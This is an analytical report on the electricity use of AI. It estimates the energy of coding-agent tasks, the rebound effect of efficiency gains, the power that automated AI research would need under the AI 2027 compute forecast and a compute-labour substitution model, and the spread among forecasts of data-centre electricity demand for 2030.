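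A coding agent calls the model many times, and each call sends the whole conversation so far. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers 752 tasks that one engineer did with Claude Code over ten weeks. Of the 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8% were cached text that the model had already processed. The model reread about 260 tokens for each one it wrote.

Dividing those totals by 752 gives an average of about five model calls and 1.3 million tokens per task. Converting tokens to energy requires a rate for each kind of token, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Couch derived rates from Epoch AI's estimate that a 100,000-token prompt with a 530-token answer takes 40 Wh. He assumed that the energy used per token is proportional to Anthropic's price for it. Compared with new input, Anthropic charges five times as much for output, 1.25 times as much for writing text to the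 cache, and a tenth as much for rereading it. On that assumption, new input takes 40 ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 390 Wh per million tokens, and the other rates follow from the price ratios.

| Kind of token | Tokens in an average task | Wh per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread from the cache | 1,250,600 | 39 | 48.8 Wh |
| New input stored in the cache | 64,200 | 490 | 31.5 Wh |
| Other new input | 220 | 390 | 0.1 Wh |
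| Output | 4,800 | 1,950 | 9.4 Wh |
| Total | 1,319,900 | | 90 Wh |

The result, 90 Wh, is about the energy used by 290 ordinary chatbot replies. Its weakest point is the price assumption, since companies set prices for commercial reasons as well as to cover costs. Vartziotis and colleagues ran the same records through two energy models and got totals of about 10 and 250 kWh, or 13 and 330 Wh per task. The low model counts no energy for reading text. The high one adds the energy of fetching the cached conversation each time the chatbot writes a token, and Vartziotis and colleagues consider its estimate at or towards the high end of what is plausible. Nobody has checked either model against measured energy use for conversations this long.

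Other heavy users have made similar calculations. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted 1,138 prompts to Claude Code over eight weeks, which triggered more than 14,000 model calls. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Unit of work | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch's median session, 24 requests | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
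| Hausfather's average prompt | 2.9 million | 150 Wh | 52 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues' average task, low model | 1.3 million | 13 Wh | 10 |
| The same task, high model | 1.3 million | 330 Wh | 250 |

Couch's and Hausfather's estimates agree partly because both assume that cached text takes a tenth as much energy as new input, and because one of the three methods behind Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh uses Couch's rates. A better check is to compare Couch's estimate with Anthropic's total power use for inference. His use came to about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's prices. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would use 85 MW for inference. An Epoch AI researcher had separately estimated Anthropic's inference power at more than 80 MW.

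Luo and colleagues metered a server while it did software repairs one at a time, and the average repair took 830 Wh. Most of that was due to the lack of batching. The server used 63 times as much energy per output token on the repairs as it did when busy with chat requests, but only twice as much as it did on single maths problems. If batching could eliminate the remaining factor of 32, the average repair would take about 26 Wh, though long conversations make that unlikely. In *AgentStop*, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran repairs from the same benchmark on a laptop, with a model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. A failed attempt took 3 Wh, and the model succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

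A total token count is a poor guide to energy use, because Couch's rates for different kinds of token differ by a factor of 50. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three coding-agent systems and found that the one with the fewest tokens used the most energy. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated that starting a new conversation for every task would cut their high estimate by at most about 60%, because an agent without its history would have to look some things up again.

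### Energy per task is falling

According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in one year. Epoch AI finds that prices have fallen too, with the cost of reaching a given level of performance dropping by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

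Much of this saving comes from smaller models that can now do what only large ones could before. Oviedo and colleagues expect further savings of 1.5 to 10 times from better models, 1.5 to 5 times from better serving software and 1.5 to 2.5 times from hardware and cooling. They estimate 8 to 20 times overall, rather than multiplying the best cases together, because the techniques overlap. Chips designed only for inference could add to that.

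Efficiency gains for agents on a given model are smaller, but they still outpace improvements in chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If FLOP per joule also rose by its usual 40%, agent work per joule grew about 2.5 times.

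A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a much larger jump between chip generations. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and counted how many agents a system could serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 servers. The power figure covers only the chips and their memory. Nvidia also tuned the GB300 software itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so some of the gap may come from tuning that the H200 could also have received.

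### Use is rising faster

Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can produce grows 3.4 times a year if model size and text length are held fixed. Demand appears to grow about tenfold a year. They estimate that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could supply between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on prompt length, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion.

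Supply can be estimated from chip sales and speed tests, but demand is much harder to estimate. One proxy is the number of tokens Google processes, which includes input as well as output and presumably many short search summaries. Another is based on the assumption that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Nobody outside the companies knows which models processed the tokens, and the number of tokens could grow tenfold while energy use fell if the models were much smaller. Even so, supply is visibly under pressure. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times.

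### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use exceeds the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient.

The condition for efficiency to lower total energy follows from a simple product:

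total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

If energy per task falls tenfold, total energy use falls only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks. Suppose use is proportional to 1/price^ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, and price falls in proportion to energy per task. Total energy use is then proportional to price^(1−ε), so it falls with the price when ε is below 1 and rises when ε is above 1. Electricity is a small part of the cost of inference, but it is reasonable to assume that price and energy fall together because most energy savings also save chip time.

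So far, efficiency gains haven't held down electricity use. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though energy per task fell tenfold. If electricity use for inference grew at the same rate, the amount of work, measured in tasks like the previous year's, must have risen at least fifteenfold. The large providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the growth came from each user running more tasks or more demanding ones. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025 while its chips were becoming more efficient.

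The IEA reports that the major providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year when the price of any given capability was falling quickly, which is consistent with a price elasticity of demand above 1. This growth overstates the rebound, though, because the models also improved, and people would have wanted more of a better product even at the old price. The figures show that use has grown faster than efficiency, but not how much of that growth resulted from efficiency gains.

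A shortage of capacity makes the rebound stronger. As long as customers are waiting, a company that learns to serve twice as many agents from a rack will do so, and the rack will draw about the same power as before. If everyone stayed on the same models, today's growth rates (tenfold a year in demand for tokens and 2.5-fold in agent work per joule) would quadruple energy use each year. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the supply of tokens is growing too slowly to allow that, and they expect prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

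Energy use depends as much on the mix of tasks as on their number. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.7 GWh. Making 10% of them long reasoning queries raises that to 1.7 GWh, and fairly modest efficiency gains bring it back to 0.8 GWh. But their calculation holds the number of queries fixed and leaves out the energy used by tools and long conversations. If 1% of the queries became 90 Wh agent tasks, the average energy per query would rise from 0.31 to 1.2 Wh.

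### Could demand level off?

Some past forecasts of computing's electricity demand were far too high. Oviedo and colleagues recall a 1999 forecast that the internet could take half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres levelled off at around 2%. A 2015 projection had data centres worldwide using 8,000 TWh in 2030, whereas the IEA now expects 950 TWh. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben reports that the energy analyst Amory Lovins also cites the 1999 forecast as a reason to treat forecasts of AI's demand as speculative.

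There is a good argument that demand for chatbots will level off, because people can read only so much. ChatGPT already has about a billion weekly users. If all eight billion people on Earth sent a hundred messages a day at 0.31 Wh each, the average load would be about 10 GW, a third of the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Chatbots use far less than that today. Ritchie relays an IEA calculation in which ten billion text queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, come to about 2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, so making chatbot replies more efficient can do very little to lower the total. Training, video, and AI built into search, advertising and office software presumably account for much of the rest, but companies don't publish a breakdown.

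The historical comparison has also weakened. Data centres now use about 5% of American electricity, well above the old plateau, and the IEA says their worldwide consumption grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections.

How much people can read doesn't limit how much agents process, since most of it never reaches a person. Hausfather's use averaged 3 kWh a day, equivalent to a constant load of 125 watts. If the world's roughly 30 million software engineers worked that way, they would need a modest amount of power, less than 4 GW. A billion office workers doing the same would need 125 GW. AI systems running research inside laboratories wouldn't need a person for each agent.

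Those totals are based on today's efficiency. If the work agents do per joule kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the billion office workers would need only 20 GW after two years, provided each gave agents no more work than Hausfather does now, which is hard to believe. Hausfather already sends simple jobs to smaller models, yet he used 11 kWh on his heaviest day, nearly four times his average, when several agents worked in parallel on a map analysis.

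## How much power would automated AI research need?

A company that automates its AI research needs electricity to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Running the researchers is a form of inference, much like running today's coding agents. Experiments can take far more power, because an AI researcher may need only minutes to write the code for a test that runs on thousands of chips for a week.

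### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Romeo Dean's supplement, *Compute Forecast* (2025), estimates the computing this would require. Dean expects the leading company to use 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027, up from an average of 250,000 in 2024, and divides the 15 million by purpose. The last column below converts his shares to power at 0.6 kW per H100-equivalent.

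| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Power in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.8 GW |
| Generating artificial training data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 2.0 GW |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 3.2 GW |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 0.5 GW |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | 1.2 GW |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0.4 GW |

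On these figures, the AI researchers use about half a gigawatt and their experiments use about six times as much, out of 9 GW for the whole company. Dean puts the company's total in December 2027 at around 10 GW.

The figure of 0.6 kW per H100-equivalent is rounded. Dean gives 0.55 kW for 2027, including cooling, while his world totals imply 0.62 kW. OpenAI's disclosures support a similar figure. Its 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 powered about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, or 1.09 kW each before cooling, 30% less than a year earlier. Two more years of the same improvement would bring this to 0.53 kW, or 0.64 kW with 20% added for cooling.

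Dean's forecast of the leading company's computing capacity has held up well so far. He expected the leader to average a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and OpenAI went from about 390,000 to 1.74 million that year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

How the company divides that compute is much less certain. Dean calls his forecasts of chip production and ownership "uncertain but informed", but he calls the section on how the company uses its chips "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also warns that this guess depends on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario, which hasn't happened. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time in *AI 2027* with what OpenAI and Google measure in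 their own work. The scenario's figure is more than 100 times too long for both companies.

Dean's starting point is also doubtful. He gives experiments 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, an average of 10,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that they took most of the company's research compute. The two probably disagree partly because they define experiments differently. Dean's "training runs" and "training data" presumably include work on models that OpenAI never released, which Epoch AI would count as experiments. Dean's categories for research add up to 65% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, fairly close to Epoch AI's 74%. That total rises to 83% by late 2027 in Dean's forecast, a much smaller change than the rise in experiments from 4% to 35% suggests.

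OpenAI's compute shifted toward inference in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company split its compute about evenly between research and inference that year, while Dean had expected research to take 68%. So far, serving paying customers has taken a larger share of the chips than he assumed.

### What half a gigawatt could run

Dean's estimate of how many AI researchers the company could run starts from an imagined inference chip with the computing capacity of 100 H100s. The chip has 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and can read 720 TB a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters, at 4 bits each, fills 5 TB. Dean leaves 11 TB for the cache, which is enough for 440 copies of the model to work at once on 20,000 tokens each. To write one more token for every copy, the chip has to read all 16 TB, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

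A thousand of these chips would draw 60 MW at 0.6 kW per H100-equivalent. They could run 440,000 copies at that speed, using about 3 joules per token. The company could instead spread the model over groups of ten chips, with only ten copies sharing each group. Each copy would then generate 1,350 tokens a second, but the same 60 MW would support only 1,000 copies, at 44 joules per token. Making an AI researcher 30 times faster therefore takes about 15 times as much energy per token.

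For late 2027, Dean chooses a compromise of 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second, after better algorithms have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters. The copies share half a gigawatt, or about 900 watts each. Dean holds their share of compute at 6% because a company with no shortage of ideas would gain little from running more copies, which would leave less compute for testing those ideas.

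### Why experiments may hold research back

Nobody can reliably tell from an idea alone whether it will improve a large model, so researchers try it on a small model, then on larger ones, and add it to a major training run only if it keeps working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, describes how researchers design each change, write the evaluations and the software to test it at scale, and catch the bugs. Agents can speed up all of that work, but they can't make a training run finish sooner on the same chips unless they find a more efficient way to do it.

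Suppose half the time in a research project goes to waiting for experiments. If agents did everything else instantly, the project would take half as long, and better agents couldn't shorten it further unless they needed fewer or smaller experiments. OpenAI expects a similar limit, and in its report calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish.

OpenAI's report also describes an accidental test of its researchers' demand for compute. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure computing environments because of concern about its hacking ability. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Allocations to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, but this was only one week at one company, and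 it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

### Can research labour replace compute?

The tests matter less if good researchers need fewer of them. A better experimenter might choose more promising ideas, or learn as much from a small run as others do from a large one. AI companies could then speed up research by adding AI researchers without adding chips for experiments. Some people expect this to lead to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms at an accelerating rate without more hardware. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to that idea.

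Economists describe the question with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI systems, and γ sets the weight given to compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort approaches a ceiling however much labour the company adds.

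The table applies the formula to a company that keeps its compute fixed and adds labour. It sets today's research effort at 1 and weights the two inputs equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

Even when the inputs are complements, the ceiling can allow a large acceleration. The ceiling also depends on how scarce labour is at the start. Compute has grown much faster than the research workforce in recent years, so companies may now have more chips than their researchers can use well. Extra labour would then help for longer than the equal weights in the table imply.

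*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, so a company that could easily replace labour with compute should have shifted strongly towards compute. If compute per employee rises by 2% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is 2.

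Whitfill and Wu's basic version gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But it treats a calculation in 2014 as equivalent to one in 2024. As the leading models grow, realistic tests of new ideas have to grow too, so the same number of FLOP allows fewer useful experiments. Their alternative version therefore replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding labour without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

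The two results come from the same companies over the same years but differ in what they count as a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu don't settle which is right. They say that the basic version has better data, but that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer.

The method behind the low estimate also pushes it towards zero almost regardless of how research works. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation they fit, as the basis for experiment compute and as a control for model size. They acknowledge that this version "could be badly wrong" because it holds the number of large experiments constant over time.

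In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 would nearly rule out a software intelligence explosion. One could happen only if each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find, and in that case human researchers could set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, the condition for an explosion is easier to meet, because the growing number of AI researchers can compensate for ideas getting harder to find.

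Later work hasn't resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the possible bottleneck, but its model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour and leaves experiment compute to future research. The evidence for either value of σ is weak, so anyone who is confident that compute will, or won't, stop AI systems from speeding up research is relying on a judgement about how experiments work.

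### What each answer means for power

Under either answer, a company could use all the electricity it can get, but the answers differ in where the power goes and how much research it produces. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, AI researchers and experiments together use 3.7 GW. If better algorithms then cut the power needed to run the AI researchers to a tenth, the company could redivide the same 3.7 GW to get as much research as possible. The production function gives the new split, using weights that match Dean's original one.

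| | AI researchers | Experiments | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 0.5 GW | 3.2 GW | 1 |
| After the saving, σ = 0 | 0.06 GW | 3.6 GW | 1.15 |
| After the saving, σ = 2.58 | 3.2 GW | 0.5 GW | 3.2 |

If labour can't replace experiments, AI researchers that use less power free a little electricity for more experiments, which raises research effort by 15%. The company would need nearly three times as much power to match the 3.2-fold gain in the last row. Electricity would then limit how fast automated research could accelerate, and most of the demand would come from training runs on ordinary AI chips.

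If labour is a good substitute, the company shifts most of its power to running researchers and gets far more research from the same supply, so an electricity shortage would slow it much less. It would still have reason to buy more power, since each additional gigawatt would be more productive, and it would want chips designed for inference. With his 6% and 35% figures, Dean comes close to assuming the first outcome, in which experiments are the limit, so his forecast can't be evidence for it.

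### What OpenAI's researchers use now

OpenAI has published more than any other company about how much its researchers use AI. In mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used over $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median was $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers used up to $23,000.

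These figures value the work at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so turning them into energy requires an estimate of energy per dollar:

- **Middle.** Couch's records of his own coding agents came to about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's prices. Using that rate assumes that OpenAI's models and prices are similar.
- **Low.** For the coding tasks that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, their low model gave 13 Wh where Couch's rates gave 90 Wh. Reducing the middle rate in the same proportion gives 11 Wh per dollar.
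- **High.** OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. If its capacity grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, the average was 1.1 GW, or about 10 TWh over the year at full power. That is roughly 620 Wh per dollar of compute. If 60 cents of each dollar at list price pays for compute, as Anthropic's reported 40% gross margin would suggest, the rate is 370 Wh per dollar.

The high rate is probably an overestimate, because chips don't run at full power all year and list prices probably include a larger margin than discounted subscriptions do.

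| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for $2,400 of AI use | 26 kWh | 180 kWh | 890 kWh |
| Average power over 24 hours | 1.1 kW | 7.5 kW | 37 kW |
| Power per 1,000 researchers | 4 MW | 30 MW | 150 MW |

The middle estimate for one researcher equals the electricity use of about six American homes. A few heavy users raise the average far above the median. In August, the top tenth of users each used nearly 12 times the median or more, so the last row also uses an assumed average of four times the median.

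Running time provides a rough check on these estimates. In October, agents worked a combined average of about 46 hours a day for each OpenAI researcher, or 5.7 eight-hour days. If each agent drew 900 watts, like the copies in Dean's forecast, they would use 41 kWh per researcher per day, which falls between the low and middle estimates.

Outside forecasts put OpenAI's capacity at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. For each thousand people in the research organisation, the low estimate of 30 MW is 0.6% of 5 GW, and the high estimate of 150 MW is 3%. Dean expected AI researchers to take 4% in 2026. The real share is smaller than he thought unless OpenAI's research organisation is very large or the high estimate is right.

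Coding-agent use is growing fast, though. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the trend in dollars, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits it. If energy use also doubled every month, the middle estimate would rise from 30 MW to 480 MW per thousand researchers in four months, close to Dean's half a gigawatt. After a year, it would reach 120 GW, four times the capacity of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Growth therefore has to slow within months, and part of the recent growth must come from people learning to use a new tool, which happens only once.

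Today's agents are still some way from being automated researchers. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that researchers complain about the agents' judgement. Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People at both companies still decide which ideas to pursue, so current spending is a poor guide to how many experiments a fully automated laboratory would run.

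OpenAI's September report showed the number of experiments per researcher rising to a record in August. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that, in the November data, this number nearly levelled off while the use of agents rose sharply. We would expect this if researchers had run out of compute for experiments. But the data don't measure the size of the experiments, and OpenAI had also tightened security in July and August in ways that disrupted some of its training. Agents may also have been doing work that doesn't lead to more experiments, such as fixing software and watching runs.

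### Taking compute from other users

An AI laboratory can increase its power use by gigawatts without increasing the world's total if it takes over chips that are already running elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, around 16 million were then operating worldwide, so the five laboratories used about 38% of the total and OpenAI alone used 11%. The remaining 62% or so went to smaller developers, open models, image and video generation, biology, and systems that choose social media posts and advertisements.

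Much of the growth in Dean's forecast comes from the leading company's rising share of the world's AI compute, which goes from 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20% three years later. With a 5% share, the company would have 5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027 and draw 3 GW. The other 6 GW in the forecast would power chips that somebody else would have used.

Companies already transfer compute to one another this way. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic got several hundred megawatts without anyone building a power station for it. A company can also move chips from serving customers to its own research. Dean expects customers' share of compute to fall from 33% to 13%, though the amount they use would still grow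 more than twentyfold.

The users who lose out pay more, switch to smaller models or order chips of their own, which adds to the world's demand for electricity later. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in 2026 and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

The leading AI companies' share of the world's compute can also grow only so far. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* suggests that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leaders hold most of the world's AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry's compute quadruples too.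 Epoch AI calculates that this would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

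## How much electricity will AI use in total, and why do forecasts differ?

The five leading AI laboratories use well under half of the world's AI chips, so an estimate of AI's total electricity use has to include many other companies that publish little about their consumption. Analysts estimate the total from equipment sales, construction plans, past growth or economic models. They agree fairly well on how much electricity data centres use today, but their forecasts of AI's worldwide use in 2030 differ by a factor of four or more.

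### What AI uses now

Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for the end of 2025 is an upper limit, and actual consumption is lower. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses the IEA's data to put AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh, an average load of 17.7 GW.

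The ceiling and the consumption estimate are compatible. If AI capacity doubled over 2025, it averaged about 22 GW, and using 155 TWh would mean running at about 80% of full power. That is somewhat high, but AI-focused data centres also contain ordinary servers, which Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, gives a similar total of 447 TWh for 2025. It attributes 95 TWh to AI servers alone. Adding a proportional share of cooling and other infrastructure brings that to 147 TWh, close to the IEA's figure. Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026. The same calculation gives 267 TWh for AI, an average load of 30 GW.

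S&P Global estimates a much higher figure of 788 TWh for 2025, which appears in the Energy Institute's annual statistics. Our World in Data attributes up to two-thirds of the difference from the IEA's figure to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes. S&P also starts from the capacity of buildings, so it has to assume how heavily their owners use them.

Data centres' electricity use varies greatly by place. The IEA estimates that in 2025 they used 224 TWh in the United States, 117 TWh in China and 72 TWh in Europe. They use about 5% of electricity in the United States, over 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

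AI's share of American electricity is harder to establish. Our World in Data puts it at around 2%. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) attributes 15 to 25% of data centre electricity to AI, or roughly 1% of the national total. Part of the gap is probably because EPRI counts AI workloads, while Our World in Data counts all the electricity used in AI-focused buildings.

### The forecasts on one scale

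Some forecasts give energy use, some give power capacity, and others give a percentage of national electricity. Data centres used an average of 48% of their installed capacity in 2025, according to IEA data, and Gartner's figures imply 49% for 2025 and 47% for 2030. At 48%, 100 GW of capacity uses 420 TWh a year, compared with 876 TWh at full use. AI sites probably use more than 48% of their capacity, so the table below converts each capacity forecast to a range of energy use, from 48% of capacity to 100%.

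Percentages can also mislead, because forecasters expect different national totals. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab compare their 649 TWh with an American total of about 5,500 TWh in 2030, while EPRI's figures imply a total of only 4,200 to 4,650 TWh. EPRI's highest forecast is therefore a larger share of American electricity (17%) than Smith and colleagues' highest (15.3%), even though it is a smaller amount of energy.

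The highest forecasts for the world come from people who study AI rather than electricity. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that AI would need 435 GW worldwide by 2030. *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, reports that figure but expects slower growth, in line with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work. It forecasts 370 GW in 2031, with growth slowing to 25% a year by then, which implies about 300 GW in 2030. The research organisation RAND forecasts up to 327 GW, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

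The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts on AI. According to the website AIgazine, the panel expects AI's share of American electricity to rise from 1% now to 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

| Forecast | What it counts | Figure for 2030 | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, central case | All data centres, world | 945 TWh | 945 |
| IEA, central case | AI-focused data centres, world | 465 TWh | 465 |
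| Gartner | All data centres, world | Over 1,200 TWh | Over 1,200 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI capacity, world | 435 GW | 1,800 to 3,800 |
| *Europe 2031* | AI capacity, world | About 300 GW | 1,300 to 2,600 |
| RAND, cited by ITU | AI capacity, world | Up to 327 GW | Up to 1,400 to 2,900 |
| EPRI | All data centres, US | 9 to 17% of electricity | 380 to 790 |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centres, US | 11.8% of electricity | 649 (521 to 843) |
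| Ostrovsky | AI capacity, US | 100 GW | 420 to 880 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI, US | 7% of electricity | 300 to 385 |

The American forecasts overlap a good deal once they are on the same scale, but the worldwide forecasts for AI don't. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or 25% growth a year. Going from 30 GW to 300 GW in five years would require 58% growth a year, and reaching 435 GW would require 71%.

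The IEA and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about how many chips the industry can make and pay for. The gap between their forecasts is too wide to be explained by how hard the chips run. In the IEA's central case, the industry adds around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. Even if it added that much every year from 2026 to 2030, the total would be only about 150 GW, including cooling and the 30 GW that already existed. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires 80 GW a year.

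The IEA's central case may be too low for AI. Gartner's forecast puts AI servers at about 395 TWh in 2027, including their share of cooling, which is 85% of what the IEA expects for 2030. The totals for all data centres will be a clearer test. Steady growth along the IEA's path would bring them to about 555 TWh in 2026, close to Gartner's 565 TWh, and to 633 TWh in 2027, well below Gartner's 702 TWh.

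### Counting chips

The IEA and Berkeley Lab both start from shipments of servers. They add up the machines sold in recent years, subtract those that have probably retired, estimate the average power of the rest and multiply by PUE to include cooling. The IEA calculates each server's power as follows:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

This method has a physical basis, because only servers that have been built can use electricity. It works reasonably well a year or two ahead, when manufacturers already have orders. Beyond that, it depends on somebody else's sales forecast. Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of the forecasts they buy from the research firm IDC and found that expected shipments of AI chips in 2030 had fallen by as much as half. Expected revenue had risen, because the industry was moving to fewer, larger and more expensive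 chips. An analyst who multiplied the old number of chips by the power of the new ones would greatly overestimate electricity use.

Assumptions about use matter just as much. The inference server that Latif and colleagues metered drew at most 82% of its rated power. If such a server draws 20% when idle and runs at the 20% utilisation that Smith and colleagues assume for 2030, it averages 32% of its rating. Raising both idle power and utilisation to 30% brings the average to 46%, so the same machine uses over 40% more electricity. In Smith and colleagues' model, this change raises the American total from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of servers. Shortening the average life of AI servers from five years to four lowers the total to 590 TWh, because fewer old machines are still running.

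Forecasters also have to make assumptions about where the chips are. Smith and colleagues' forecast for the United States is 52% higher than the IEA's 426 TWh, although the two use broadly the same methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments. For example, they assume that all the custom AI chips designed by companies such as Google and Amazon go to American data centres, because IDC doesn't separate out those that go elsewhere. Google rents out time on some of its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan, so the assumed American share is certainly too high, but nobody knows by how much.

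The two forecasts can't both be right. If American data centres used 649 TWh, the IEA's world total would leave 296 TWh for all other countries combined. The IEA expects China alone to use 277 TWh, which would leave 19 TWh for the rest.

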